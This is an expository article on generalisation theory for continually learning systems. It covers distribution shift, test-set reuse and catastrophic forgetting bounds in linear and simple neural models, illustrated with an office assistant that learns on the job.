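# Generalisation in Continual and Meta-Online Learning, and What It Means for Long-Running Agents

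## What generalisation means for a system that keeps learning

Continual learning is the study of machine learning systems that keep learning after deployment. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) observes that most of today's AI systems stay static after deployment while the world around them changes. Engineers train a model on a large body of data, test it on held-out examples, release it, and leave it unchanged until its performance has dropped enough to justify training another. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) calls this routine "train-then-fix".

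The theory of generalisation was developed for models that are trained once and then left unchanged. A model generalises if it does well on data that played no part in its training, and for a fixed model and a fixed source of data, guarantees of this are easy to calculate. A system that keeps learning violates the assumptions behind those guarantees. Researchers studying such systems long focused on one problem, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how the field has since expanded to include agents (programs that use a language model to take actions, such as sending emails) that improve after their release.

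An AI assistant might start work at a firm on 2 January, stay for a year and keep learning on the job. It reads each request, decides what is needed, and then books the meeting, files the invoice or passes the matter to a person. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote at a conference on lifelong learning, Chan (2025) raised far larger cases for discussion: half of the world's adults with a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives, or every Fortune 500 company with its own model, updated every minute.

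### One model and one source

In December, before the launch, the firm tests the assistant on 10,000 randomly chosen past requests that were not used in training. Each request scores 0 if the assistant handles it correctly and 1 if not, a scoring rule known as 0–1 loss. Suppose the assistant gets 500 wrong, so its measured error is 5%. Its true error, which nobody can observe directly, is the probability that it mishandles a new request from the same source.

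Hoeffding's inequality connects the two numbers. It limits how far the average of independent quantities, each between 0 and 1, is likely to stray from its expected value. In the form that Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) give in their lecture notes, for one fixed classifier and n independent examples,

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

If δ is the risk of being wrong that the firm will accept, setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for the margin gives ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is √(3.689 / 20,000), or about 0.014. So the assistant's true error lies between roughly 3.6% and 6.4%, with 95% confidence. The margin doesn't depend on the model's size or how it learned. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

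The calculation needs test examples that are independent of the model, because the formula treats them as random draws made after the model was fixed. Vaishnavh Nagarajan's thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows why the training data can't be used in the same formula. The training examples determined the model, and a model can memorise them, making no errors on them and many on everything else. The thesis adds that a held-out test, however precise, doesn't explain why the model does well. Without an explanation, the firm has no basis for predicting the assistant's error once conditions change.

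### When the source changes

In April the firm replaces its accounting software, and the requests change with it. How much can this add to the error? For 0–1 loss there is an exact ceiling. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to any single event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The assistant's error is the probability of one such event, that it gets a request wrong. Its error under the new distribution therefore differs from its error under the old one by at most TV(P, Q). If this distance is 0.2, a true error of 5% can rise to 25%. With the sampling margin included, the December test supports only the claim that the error under the new distribution is below 26.4%.

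The error can reach this ceiling. Suppose one request in five now concerns the new software, and these requests replace ones the assistant used to handle correctly. If it gets all of them wrong, its error rises to 25%. If it gets all of them right, its error stays at 5%. The December score is the same in both cases, so the firm can't use it to predict which will happen. The distributions are over pairs of a request and its correct handling, so the bound also covers cases where the requests stay the same but the correct handling changes, as when new expense rules make last month's right answer wrong.

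In practice, even small changes in the source of the data make models perform worse. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how researchers rebuilt the test sets of two standard image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model they tried did substantially worse on the new images. Hardt and Recht conclude that generalisation in the classical sense is about doing well on more data from the same source, and "decidedly *not* about doing well on data from other sources".

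### When the model changes

Now suppose the requests stay the same, but every night the firm trains the assistant on the day's work, adjusting its weights (the numerical parameters of the network). By the next morning, the firm is using a different model from the one tested in December.

One crude bound still holds. With 0–1 loss, the error can change only on requests that the two versions handle differently, so if the new version disagrees with the December version on 3% of requests, the error has changed by at most three percentage points. The firm can count disagreements without knowing the right answers, so the bound is easy to compute. But it becomes nearly useless if the assistant learns a lot, because the assistant will then disagree with its December version on many requests.

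The obvious remedy is to test again every night. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the sample sizes needed. To keep the 0.014 margin for all 365 versions at once with 95% confidence, the firm must divide its 5% risk among 365 tests, which raises the number of examples per test from 10,000 to about 26,000. If the scores never influence what the assistant learns next, one set of 26,000 examples will serve for the whole year. If the scores do influence learning, for example because the firm discards updates that score badly, later versions depend on the test set, and the simple way to restore the guarantee is to collect a fresh set every night. That takes about 9.5 million marked requests over the year, and the calculation still assumes that the source of requests never changes.

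Reusing one test set can, in principle, make a useless predictor look good. Hardt and Recht show this for yes-or-no questions by generating k random predictors, keeping those that beat chance on the test set, and letting them vote. The resulting predictor is no better than a coin toss on new data, but its score on the n test examples beats chance by an amount of the order of √(k/n). For 365 predictors and 10,000 examples, √(k/n) is about 0.19. Results in practice have been better than this worst case. In the replications, the models that scored best on the old test sets also tended to score best on the new ones. One explanation Hardt and Recht offer is that real models tend to get the same examples wrong. It is unclear whether results would also be better than the worst case for a system that updates itself hundreds of times a year. Chan warns that a model under continual evaluation may adapt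 to the evaluations, especially if it learns from their results, and adds that current evaluation methods cost too much to run continually.

Both changes usually happen together. *Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 experiment in which Lazaridou and colleagues trained a language model on news from 1969 to 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. The model did worse on the newer articles, mostly on names and new words such as "Covid-19". Updating it on those articles cut its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) by 10% for 2018 and 2019 but raised it by 5% for all earlier years, so the model was worse overall when every year was weighted equally.

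### Tasks, streams and kinds of learning

The assistant's year falls into stretches: the ordinary months before April, the months with the new software, a period from July when the firm absorbs a smaller company whose staff write in another language, and the closing of the accounts in December. A task is a stretch of experience in which the data come from one fixed source. A stream is the whole sequence in the order the assistant meets it, and it is non-stationary if its source changes over time. Benchmarks have sharp boundaries between tasks. Split-MNIST, one of the simplest, divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. The boundaries in office work are less clear. *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning*, a survey (Son, Lee and Kim, 2023), distinguishes methods that receive a label for each task from methods that work without one.

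Continual learning means learning from a non-stationary stream, with updates that persist and no retraining from scratch. Verwimp and colleagues place it between two naive policies. The firm could train the assistant on each month's requests alone, which tends to erase what it learned before. Or it could retrain the assistant every month on everything so far, which is very expensive for large models. The usual test, described in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, draws new training and test data from the current source at each step, updates the model on the training data, and scores it on all the test data so far.

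Online learning instead counts the loss on every request, including those from the first week. The assistant receives a request, acts, learns the outcome, and updates before the next request. If it sends an invoice to the wrong client in January, that error adds to its total loss even if it would never repeat the mistake in December. A continual-learning test of the December model would not count the error. Much of online learning theory allows the data to change, even arbitrarily, although Son and colleagues describe online learning as assuming a stationary stream.

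Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", uses two loops. In the inner loop, a learning procedure trains a model on data from one task. In the outer loop, the system adjusts that procedure, such as its starting parameters or step size, so that the inner loop works better on later tasks. This normally happens in advance, on a large collection of tasks. For example, a supplier with records from several hundred offices could use them to prepare an assistant that adapts quickly to a new office. Chelsea Finn and colleagues, in *Online Meta-Learning* (2019), objected that this approach ignores the sequential nature of experience. They proposed a setting in which tasks arrive one at a time and the system improves how it learns as it goes.

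Meta-online learning makes each task an online problem too. Denevi, Stamos and colleagues (2019) study this case in *Online-Within-Online Meta-Learning*. An inner algorithm learns round by round within each task, and an outer algorithm tunes it from task to task. The aim is a low cumulative error, averaged over the tasks. The office assistant, having adapted to new software in April and a new language in July, should make fewer mistakes while learning new expense rules in October. The name is not settled, and Son and colleagues use "meta-online learning" for a system that trains on a fixed set of streams before deployment.

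### Where the learning is kept

So far the assistant has learned by changing its weights, but it can also learn in other ways. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three places where a system can keep what it learns. The first is the current context, the text available to the model during a session. If a manager writes that she takes no meetings on Fridays, the assistant can respect this until the session ends, when the information is lost. The second is an external store, such as a file of notes or a library of written procedures, which the assistant can consult in later sessions without changing its weights. The third is the weights themselves, where a change affects every later session and may also affect unrelated behaviour. A system can use all three at once.

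For the guarantee, "the model" has to mean the whole system that turns a request into an action. An assistant with frozen weights and eleven months of notes is a different function from the one the firm tested in December. This is easy to overlook because the version number hasn't changed.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recovers a guarantee in this situation, provided the agent is stable and its tasks meet two conditions. The agent's language model is fixed, while the surrounding program, the skills, the archive and the memory of feedback change from round to round. Stability is measured by how much the final agent would differ if one task in its history were replaced with another from the same source and every later update were rerun. If no single task makes much difference, performance on past tasks is a fair guide to performance on new ones. The source may differ between rounds,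 but the tasks must be independent of one another, and the source must be exogenous, meaning that the agent's behaviour does not influence it. Office work can violate both conditions. A clumsy reply on Monday can lead to a complaint on Tuesday, and colleagues who notice what the assistant does well will send it more of the same work.

### What a static test leaves open

A test before release measures one version of the system on data from one source. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that full retesting after each update is workable for a system with a few well-defined tasks but impossible for a general-purpose one that learns separately from each user. Four questions about the assistant's year remain open.

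- Does it keep its old skills? Forgetting is the error on earlier tasks that results from learning later ones.
- Does it do well on new data? Generalisation error is the expected error on fresh data, as opposed to the error on the data used for training.
- Can it still learn? Plasticity is the ability of a trained network to learn something new as well as a fresh network would.
- How much harm does it do while learning? This is the total loss from all the mistakes made along the way, including those that the system later learns to avoid.

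A system can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. An assistant that never updates forgets nothing but mishandles the new invoices from April onwards. One that adapts to every change within a day may have forgotten by December how to close the accounts. One that ends the year with an excellent test score may have paid many bills twice while it was learning.

Harm also depends on how the losses are distributed, which a total or an average doesn't show. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that training a system online bounds its regret (its total loss minus that of some reference policy) only in the average case, so single errors could still occur. An assistant that mishandles one request in ten thousand has a very low average error rate, but if that request is a fraudulent instruction to transfer the firm's reserves,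 learning from the mistake won't recover the money.

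## Forgetting: when learning a new task destroys an old one

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is a sharp loss of old skills during new training. For example, two weeks of training on the new accounting software might leave the office assistant unable to book travel. This can happen because both skills depend on the same weights, and each update changes those weights to reduce the error on the current data, ignoring the old data.

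Large networks are too complicated to calculate exactly how much a new task will damage an old one. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) therefore studied one of the simplest models in which forgetting occurs, a linear model with more weights than it needs to fit any one task.

### Learning as projection

A linear model with d weights, written as a vector w, predicts the number w·x for an input x. Task m consists of a matrix X_m, whose rows are the inputs, and a vector y_m of correct answers. Each task has fewer than d independent inputs, so infinitely many weight vectors fit it perfectly. These form the task's solution space, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Evron and colleagues assume joint realisability, meaning that at least one weight vector fits every task, and scale the problem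 so that the loss on a task never exceeds 1. Let w* be the shortest vector that fits every task.

The learner starts at w₀ = 0 and takes the tasks one at a time. It runs gradient descent on each task until the squared error is zero, with no access to earlier data and no protection against forgetting. Gradient descent on a linear model changes the weights only along the directions of the current inputs, so it ends at the solution nearest to its starting point, which is the projection of the old weights onto the new task's solution space.

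Every solution space contains w*, so the same projection acts on the error vector w − w*. Let P_t be the projection that removes from a vector everything lying along the inputs of the t-th task. Then

w_t − w* = P_t (w_{t−1} − w*),

and applying this k times gives

w_k − w* = P_k ⋯ P₂ P₁ (w₀ − w*).

A projection never lengthens a vector, so training on a task never moves the weights further from w*. The model can still forget, because its loss on an old task depends on the direction of the remaining error as well as its length.

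Evron and colleagues define forgetting after k tasks as the average loss of the current weights on all the tasks so far:

F(k) = (1/k) Σ ‖X_t w_k − y_t‖², summed over t = 1, …, k.

Each of these losses was zero just after the learner fitted the task, so F(k) is also the average increase in loss since then. The forgetting of a task order is called catastrophic if the worst-case F(k) over all jointly realisable tasks does not shrink to zero as k grows.

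### Two tasks at an angle

Two weights and one example per task are enough to show forgetting. Let the inputs be x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (cos θ, sin θ), and let the true weights be w* = (0, 1). The right answers are 0 for the first task and sin θ for the second. Each task's solution space is a line through w*, and the two lines cross at angle θ.

The starting weights (0, 0) already solve task 1. Fitting task 2 moves them along x₂ to sin θ · (cos θ, sin θ). The model's prediction for x₁ changes from 0 to sin θ cos θ, so the loss on task 1 becomes sin²θ cos²θ, which is 0.029 at 10° and 0.25 at 45°. This is the largest loss at any angle, even though fitting task 2 at 45° reduces the distance to the true weights from 1 to 0.71.

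Now let the learner alternate between the two tasks. Each further fit multiplies the length of the error by cos θ, so after k fits the length is cos^(k−1) θ. The loss on the task it did not fit last is

(cos²θ)^(k−1) · sin²θ.

(F(k) is half of this, because the loss on the other task is zero.) After ten fits the loss is 0.001 at 45° but 0.023 at 10°. The loss at 45° was higher at first but has almost disappeared, while the loss at 10°, where the tasks are similar, has hardly fallen.

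The two factors in the formula explain the reversal. sin²θ is the share of the remaining error that affects the old task, and it is small when the tasks are similar. cos²θ is the share of the squared error that remains after each fit. Each fit removes half of the squared error at 45° but only 3% at 10°, where the second task adds almost no information to the first. The loss is greatest when cos²θ = (k−1)/k, which gives an angle of 45° after two fits, 18° after ten and about 6° after a hundred. Even at the worst angle, F(k) falls roughly as 1/(2ek), where e is about 2.718. The distance to w* has no such bound across all angles, because it can shrink arbitrarily slowly when θ is near zero.

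### No forgetting and total forgetting

When a task has several examples, its inputs span a plane or a larger space, and several angles, called the principal angles, describe how two such spaces lie relative to each other. Evron and colleagues prove that learning a second task leaves the first intact, whatever the right answers are, exactly when every principal angle is 0° or 90°. At 90° the second task changes only weights that the first doesn't use. At 0° one task's inputs lie within the span of the other's, so either the model has already solved the second task or solving it also solves the first.

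Evron and colleagues note that this agrees with experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues, who found little forgetting in large neural networks when two tasks were either very similar or very different. It conflicts with an earlier theoretical claim by Doan and colleagues that more similar tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues attribute the conflict to a loose upper bound in the earlier work. In their own analysis, similar tasks do become the worst case, but only after several repetitions.

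A long sequence of tasks can cause much more forgetting than any pair. Evron and colleagues construct sequences in which each task appears once and F(k) comes within O(1/√k) of its maximum of 1. Consecutive tasks are similar, so the error hardly shrinks. Most tasks are also close to the first one and almost at right angles to the last, so the remaining error affects nearly all of them.

In a two-dimensional version of this, the sequence starts with task 1 from the example above, and each new task turns the solution line by one degree until it has turned through 90°. The squared length of the error is multiplied by cos²(1°) each time, so after 90 turns it is still 0.973. All of that error now lies along x₁, so the loss on task 1 is also 0.973, whereas a single jump of 90° would have caused no forgetting. If 910 copies of task 1 come before the 90 turning tasks, the average loss over all 1,000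 tasks is 0.93.

Throughout the slow turn, the model's loss on each new task is at most 0.0003 even before it trains on that task. Someone who tested the model only on new tasks would see almost no error and miss that it was forgetting nearly everything it had learned earlier.

### Cyclic order

Catastrophic forgetting of this kind disappears if the tasks come round again in a fixed cycle, as months and pay days do. For T tasks in a cycle, with T at least 3, Evron and colleagues prove that after k fits

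F(k) ≤ T² · min(1/√k, d/k),

provided that the learner has completed more than T cycles. They also construct cases in which forgetting is at least T²/(24ek).

These guarantees take effect slowly. Suppose the assistant has twelve monthly tasks and fits each once a year. The bound doesn't apply until the assistant has worked for more than twelve years, and the part independent of d falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only after 20,736 fits, or 1,728 years. The true worst case may be far better, since the lower bound at that point is about 0.0001. *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Cyclic Forgetting* (Swartworth, Needell and colleagues, 2023) narrowed the gap between the upper and lower bounds with an upper bound of order T²/m after m cycles, regardless of the number of weights.

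Such bounds have to cover the least favourable tasks. When each task has a single example, the learner's update is the same as a method for solving linear equations that Stefan Kaczmarz published in 1937. Yu and Diakonikolas (2026), in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, bound its error in terms of the tasks themselves. For inputs of length 1, the total squared error over all tasks after m cycles is at most

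(r − 1) · C · ‖w₀ − w*‖² / m,

where r is the number of independent inputs and C is at most the sum, over all pairs of tasks, of the squared cosine of the angle between their inputs. If all the inputs are at right angles, C is zero. If all are parallel, r − 1 is zero. In both cases one cycle is enough to learn everything. The bound also depends on the order within the cycle, and it explains why a fixed cycle beats random order when the tasks are only weakly related.

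Language models also behave differently when their training material repeats in a cycle. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) studied models trained on documents in a fixed, repeating sequence, with several updates per document. The models forgot each document after moving on but began to recover it before seeing it again. The linear bounds concern the average over all tasks, so they don't describe this forgetting and recovery within a cycle.

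### Random order

Evron and colleagues show that if the learner instead draws each task at random from a pool of T tasks, expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r)/k, where d is the number of weights, r is the average number of independent inputs per task, and k is the number of tasks fitted so far. The bound grows with the number of weights but no longer depends on the size of the pool. For a model with a million weights and tasks with 1,000 independent inputs each, the bound is uninformative until the learner has fitted about nine million tasks.

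Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, removed the dependence on d by treating fitting a whole task as one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which updates a model using a small random part of the data at a time. The loss for this step is half the squared distance from the weights to the task's solution space. Its gradient points away from the nearest solution and is as long as the distance to it, so one step of size 1 lands on that solution, which is where training to convergence would end.

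By Pythagoras's theorem, each fit reduces the squared length of the error by the square of the distance the weights move. The squared length starts at ‖w*‖² and can't fall below zero, so over k fits the average squared move is at most ‖w*‖²/k. When tasks are drawn at random, the distance the weights must move for the next task also measures how badly the current model does on a typical task, so the models along the way are good on average. But the user is left with the last model, which might be worse than average, and earlier proofs about the last model mostly needed steps smaller than 1.

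Evron, Levinstein and colleagues proved that the expected loss of the last model falls at least as fast as 1/k^(1/4), whatever the number of weights or tasks. They obtained the same rate when the learner sees each task in the pool only once, in random order, so random order is enough to prevent catastrophic forgetting even without repetition. This casts some doubt on popular benchmarks, many of which present randomly generated tasks. A method that seems to prevent forgetting on such a benchmark may owe part of its success to the order of the tasks.

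Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, improved the rate by adding a penalty, (λ/2)‖w − w_{t−1}‖², which discourages the weights from moving far during a task. With a well-chosen fixed λ, the loss after k tasks falls as log k / k. With a λ that increases from task to task, it falls as 1/k, and they show that no algorithm can beat that rate in the worst case, because some tasks may not have appeared yet. Limiting the number of training steps per task works the same way as the penalty. Both choices of λ depend on k, so the learner must know the number of tasks in advance. Over 1,000 tasks, the increasing penalty grows about 500-fold, so the learner adapts far less to late tasks than to early ones.

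Until 2026, nobody knew whether the penalty was necessary. Attia and colleagues had reached a rate of 1/k^(1/2) without one, and Dereziński and Dong improved this to 1/k^(3/4) in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026). Two months later, in June, they reached 1/k with a proof found by AI, which *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) describes. Google's Gemini suggested a link to a distant branch of mathematics but supported it with faulty references, and OpenAI's ChatGPT used the suggestion to write a complete proof.

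The proof starts from the fact that the model's expected error on a new task equals the improvement that one more task would bring. Because the tasks are drawn at random, a history with one task deleted has the same distribution as a history one task shorter. If each of the k tasks is deleted separately, the effects sum to less than a fixed constant, so the average effect of one deletion is of order 1/k.

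Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, gave a simpler proof in October. Their bound on expected forgetting is 10R²‖w*‖²/k, where R is the largest factor by which any task's data matrix can stretch a vector. The table instead compares bounds on the average loss over the whole pool, with R and ‖w*‖ set to 1. These later papers define loss as half the squared error, so the largest possible loss is 0.5.

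| Learner | Bound after k tasks | Value at k = 1,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2/k^(1/4) | 0.36 | Evron, Levinstein and colleagues |
| Fixed penalty | 5 ln k / k | 0.035 | Levinstein and colleagues |
| Increasing penalty | 20/(k + 1) | 0.020 | Levinstein and colleagues |
| No penalty | 4.5/k | 0.0045 | Schliserman and Koren |

The simplest learner therefore achieves the optimal rate by itself, at least when the tasks come in random order and share a solution.

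### Tasks that contradict each other

Joint realisability excludes tasks that conflict. If the firm's new expense rules reverse the old ones, for example, no single setting of the weights can satisfy both. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues say they make this assumption partly to rule out cases where forgetting is beneficial. A later section discusses whether a learner should keep everything it has learned.

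The guarantee fails without this assumption. For example, a single input might have the right answer 0 in half the tasks and 1 in the other half, in random order. A learner that fits each task completely always repeats the latest answer, so its mean squared error over the tasks stays at 0.5 however long it trains. Always predicting 0.5 would halve that error. Schliserman and Koren's more general bound includes a term for such disagreement, which doesn't shrink as tasks accumulate. Smaller steps would shrink this term, but training to convergence on every task amounts to a fixed step size of 1.

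### Beyond linear models

The usual argument for applying these results to neural networks is that very wide networks, in one training regime, change their weights so little that their outputs are almost linear in the weights. Such networks can often fit all their tasks at once, which also makes joint realisability more plausible. The argument is weaker for networks whose internal features change a lot during training, because the angles between tasks then change too.

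Other work relaxes the assumption of linearity. Schliserman and Koren's analysis covers a form of linear classification, with extra logarithmic factors. *Last Iterate Convergence of Incremental Methods as a Model of Forgetting*, by Cai and Diakonikolas, extends the cyclic case to general convex losses, which have no misleading local minima. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) begins to extend the theory to some deep networks.

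For non-convex losses in general, the kind that neural networks have, the conditions become severe. One bound in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) requires that

2cL²(eN)^(cβ(T−1)) < N,

where N is the number of training steps per task, T the number of tasks and c the initial learning rate, while L and β limit the slope and curvature of the loss. With a fixed learning rate the left side grows exponentially with T, so on a long enough stream the condition fails.

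Experiments offer some support for the linear theory. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues cite a study by Lesort and colleagues, who trained networks on randomly chosen classes of images using ordinary SGD, with no protection against forgetting. Forgetting diminished as the number of tasks grew. However, the tasks came in random order, which is the favourable case in the theory.

### Streams that never return to old tasks

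After April, no request at the firm concerns the old accounting software. The cyclic bounds don't apply here because they hold only after many complete cycles. The random-order bounds don't need any particular task to return, but they assume that late tasks come from the same pool as early ones, so that later training keeps correcting the same errors. A permanent change of software violates that assumption. The guarantees for Levinstein and colleagues' penalties don't apply either, because their proofs also assume random order.

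The main general result for a stream in arbitrary order is that forgetting can be almost total. The stream used to show this changes slowly and never reverses direction, which is close to how work changes in practice. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues remark that real tasks often change gradually and suggest that gradually changing datasets would make harder and more relevant benchmarks. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) gives upper bounds on expected forgetting for learners that pass through their data once, with convex losses, and shows how these bounds depend on the amount of data and the similarity and order of the tasks. It leaves matching lower bounds and non-convex losses to future work.

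In the linear model, a learner can avoid forgetting entirely by recording which directions in weight space the earlier tasks depend on and penalising movement in those directions only. Levinstein and colleagues note that a full record guarantees zero loss on every task seen so far. In the worst case it takes memory proportional to d², or about 10¹⁸ numbers for a model with a billion weights. Practical methods keep a smaller approximation, often one number per weight, and lose the guarantee. A learner can also store old examples and retrain on them, which the next section covers together with error on new data.

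## Error on new data after a sequence of tasks

Most of the guarantees in the previous section concern old training examples, but the firm cares about new requests. An assistant that memorised every old invoice would show no forgetting on those invoices but might still mishandle a new one. If some old records contained clerical errors, an assistant that stopped reproducing those errors would seem to have forgotten something, although it would handle new invoices better.

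Forgetting can also be negative when measured on fresh data. Evron and colleagues' measure starts at zero and cannot fall below it, but error on fresh data is usually above zero when a task ends, so a later, related task can reduce it.

### An exact formula for linear models

Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, calculated forgetting and error on fresh data exactly for linear models with more weights than examples. As in the previous section, the learner fits each task completely and stops at the nearest solution. But each task i has its own true weights w*ᵢ, so tasks may conflict. Each task has n examples with random inputs in all d dimensions, and each answer has noise of variance σ². The error of a model w on task i is ‖w − w*ᵢ‖², which equals its expected squared error on fresh, noise-free examples.

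Fitting n examples changes the weights along n of the d directions and leaves a share ρ = 1 − n/d alone. After T tasks, the expected error, averaged over all of them, is

G = (ρ^T / T) Σᵢ ‖w*ᵢ‖² + (1/T) Σᵢ (1 − ρ) ρ^(T−i) Σₖ ‖w*ₖ − w*ᵢ‖² + (1 − ρ^T) dσ² / (d − n − 1).

The three terms are, in order, what the model has yet to learn, the conflict between tasks, and the noise the model has fitted. In the conflict term, the factor ρ^(T−i) gives recent tasks the most influence on the weights.

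Expected forgetting is the average rise in error on tasks 1 to T − 1 since the model learned each one:

F = 1/(T − 1) · Σ_{i<T} [ −(ρ^i − ρ^T) ‖w*ᵢ‖² + Σ_{j>i} c_ij ‖w*ᵢ − w*ⱼ‖² + (ρ^i − ρ^T) dσ² / (d − n − 1) ],

with c_ij = (1 − ρ)(ρ^(T−i) − ρ^(j−i) + ρ^(T−j)).

The negative term represents the further progress that later examples bring, and the other terms again represent conflict and noise. For two tasks with true weights of length 1 and no noise, the formula reduces to (1 − ρ)(‖w*₁ − w*₂‖² − ρ), so forgetting is negative when the squared distance between the tasks is below ρ. The table gives values for 100 examples per task.

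| Weights | Second task | Forgetting | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Same as the first | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 200 | At right angles to the first | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | Same as the first | −0.01 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | At right angles to the first | 0.01 | 1.00 |

A model that always predicts zero has an average error of 1. When the inputs are spread evenly over all dimensions, 100 examples provide little information about 10,000 weights. The large model therefore learns almost nothing, which is why it forgets so little. A forgetting score is hard to interpret without the error beside it.

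Noise increases error most when the model has barely enough weights to fit the data. After two tasks of 100 examples each, noise with variance σ² adds about 102σ² to the average error of a model with 102 weights, 1.5σ² with 200 weights and 0.02σ² with 10,000. If the model has fewer weights than examples, the last task alone determines its final weights, apart from noise, and forgetting equals the average squared distance between that task's true weights and those of earlier tasks. Lin and colleagues conclude that extra weights are most likely to help when noise is high or tasks differ a lot.

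Greater similarity between tasks always lowers the average error, but it can increase forgetting. Lin and colleagues give an example with four tasks, in which tasks 1 and 2 have nothing in common with tasks 3 and 4. In their formula, c₁₂ is negative if ρ is below about 0.62, which means fewer than about 2.6 weights per example. Making tasks 1 and 2 more alike then increases forgetting, because the model does better on task 2 at first and its error rises more when it learns tasks 3 and 4. Lin and colleagues also found that greater similarity could increase forgetting when they trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits.

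Task order also affects forgetting and average error. To minimise forgetting, dissimilar tasks should come early and next to each other. With two kinds of task in equal numbers, strict alternation is best in sequences of four or six tasks. This fits the slowly turning sequence in the previous section, where similar neighbours led to nearly total forgetting. The order that minimises average error can be different. If all the true weights have the same length, the task least like the others should come first, since later tasks have more influence on the learned weights. A firm can rarely choose when its work changes, so these results are more useful for recognising a risky task history than for planning the order of tasks.

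Recent tasks also affect transfer to a new task more than older ones do, because a task's influence shrinks by a factor of ρ with every task that follows it. Lin and colleagues therefore modified TRGP, a method that reuses knowledge from related tasks, to give more weight to recent ones. This raised its accuracy from 74.46% to 75.31% on Split CIFAR-100, a benchmark that divides 100 classes of images into successive tasks. In *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, He, Bai and Yang (2026) applied a similar analysis to a learner that freezes most of its weights and trains only a few on each new task. They found that freezing causes less forgetting than training every weight when the tasks' true weights are close together.

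### When the inputs change

In Lin and colleagues' model, the inputs always come from the same distribution and only the right answers change. New software might instead change the inputs and keep the answers, for example by presenting the same invoices in a different layout. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case for two tasks. The second task keeps the answers of the first but randomly rotates its inputs within a share α of the dimensions. The inputs stay the same at α = 0 and are rotated across all dimensions at α = 1.

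Let ρ again be the share of directions that fitting one task leaves alone. For large d, the worst-case expected forgetting, scaled by the size of the data and the true weights, is a polynomial in α and ρ. It has two simple limits:

- α²(1 − α)² as ρ approaches 1, when the model has many spare weights
- 2α at ρ = 0, when it has none.

With many spare weights, forgetting is greatest at intermediate similarity, where it reaches 0.0625, and disappears at both extremes. With no spare weights, it rises steadily as the tasks become less similar. The difference comes from the angles described in the previous section. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles, so learning one task hardly affects the other. In two dimensions they are 45° apart on average, which is the worst angle for a pair of tasks.

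The formula measures loss on the old training examples, but error on new data followed the same pattern in simulations. Goldfarb and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on handwritten digits and then on the same digits with a central square of pixels scrambled. In networks with 400 units per layer, forgetting was worst when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide in the 28-pixel-wide images. In networks with 20 units per layer, partial and complete scrambling caused about the same amount of forgetting.

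These results weaken the case for preventing forgetting by using a larger model alone. Goldfarb and colleagues object that, in the limit of many weights, Lin and colleagues' model does no better than always predicting zero, as the table above suggests. In Goldfarb and colleagues' own model, which allows any data for the first task, some forgetting remains no matter how many weights there are.

### A neural network with unrelated tasks

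Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, proved that a neural network trained by plain gradient descent can learn a sequence of tasks with little forgetting on new data. The points in each task form four clusters, one at each end of two perpendicular lines. The two clusters on one line are labelled +1 and the two on the other −1, an arrangement known as XOR that no linear classifier can separate. Each task's lines are perpendicular to those of every other task. The network has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs.

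If the network has fitted an old task completely, its error on fresh data from that task can later rise by at most the rise in its loss on the old training examples plus the "delayed generalization gap". This gap is the difference between error on fresh data and loss on the training examples, measured after the later tasks instead of straight after the old one.

For T tasks with D-dimensional inputs, both parts shrink to zero as D grows if, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

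- each task has about D²T examples
- the hidden layer has at least D⁸T⁴ units
- the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is about D².

The proof also assumes low noise and lets the number of tasks grow only very slowly with D. For three tasks in ten dimensions, these conditions amount to 300 examples per task and about eight billion hidden units.

The required width comes partly from the bound on the delayed gap. For task k it is of the order of

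(S/n) · exp(S(T − k + 1)/√m),

where S is the learning rate times the number of steps and m is the number of hidden units. With S = 100 and three tasks, the exponential factor for the first task is about 20 at 10,000 units and almost exactly 1 at eight billion.

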